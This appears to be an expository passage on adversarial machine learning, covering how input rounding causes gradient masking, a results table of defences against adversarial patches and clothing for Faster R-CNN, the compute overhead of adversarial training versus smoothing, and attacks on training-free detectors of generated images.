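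Rounding shows why this usually gives no guarantee. With eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, pixels of 0.53 and 0.56 both become 0.57, and a change of 0.03 disappears. But 0.49 becomes 0.43 while 0.52 becomes 0.57, so the same change grows to 0.14. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can target pixels near a rounding boundary.

Rounding also causes gradient masking, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. Athalye and colleagues overcome this by using the real rounding step in the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient.

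The *PBCAT* paper tested four image-cleaning methods against an attacker who knew about them. The first two columns of scores come from photographs of people, with and without a printed patch. The last two come from computer-generated scenes in which people wear adversarial clothing. All scores are for Faster R-CNN.

| Defence | Unaltered photographs | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
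|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| EPGF | 95.1 | 43.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training, faint change only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Cleaning did little harm to unaltered photographs, and Jedi and SAC gave some protection against patches, which they were designed to find. SAC is called the best defence without adversarial training in the paper's text, but Jedi's score is higher. LGS did worse than no defence. All four cleaning methods failed almost completely against printed clothing. Adversarial training on faint changes did far better, even though those changes look nothing like the clothing.

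### Overhead in training and overhead in use

A November 2025 preprint on malware detection reports an overhead of 8 to 12 times for adversarial training and 4 to 22 times for smoothing. The first range probably refers to training time, since attacks of 7 to 11 steps need 8 to 12 passes per batch. Smoothing adds most of its computation when the detector is in use. If its range reflects the number of copies, four copies are too few for any guarantee at the confidence level used above, and 22 give only a very short one.

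On that reading, the two ranges overlap but describe different overheads. A team incurs the first once per training run and the second for every file it scans, so the better choice depends on how many files it scans between training runs. It also depends on how each method, or any faster alternative, performs against an attacker who knows about it. AARD and the image-cleaning methods show how much an informed attack can change the result.

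Some detectors of generated images need no training of their own. They usually compute a score with an existing network, for example by measuring how much its features change when the image changes slightly. Research from August 2026 found that these detectors are also vulnerable to attack. Although the network was not trained for the task, an attacker can still follow its gradients to change the score.
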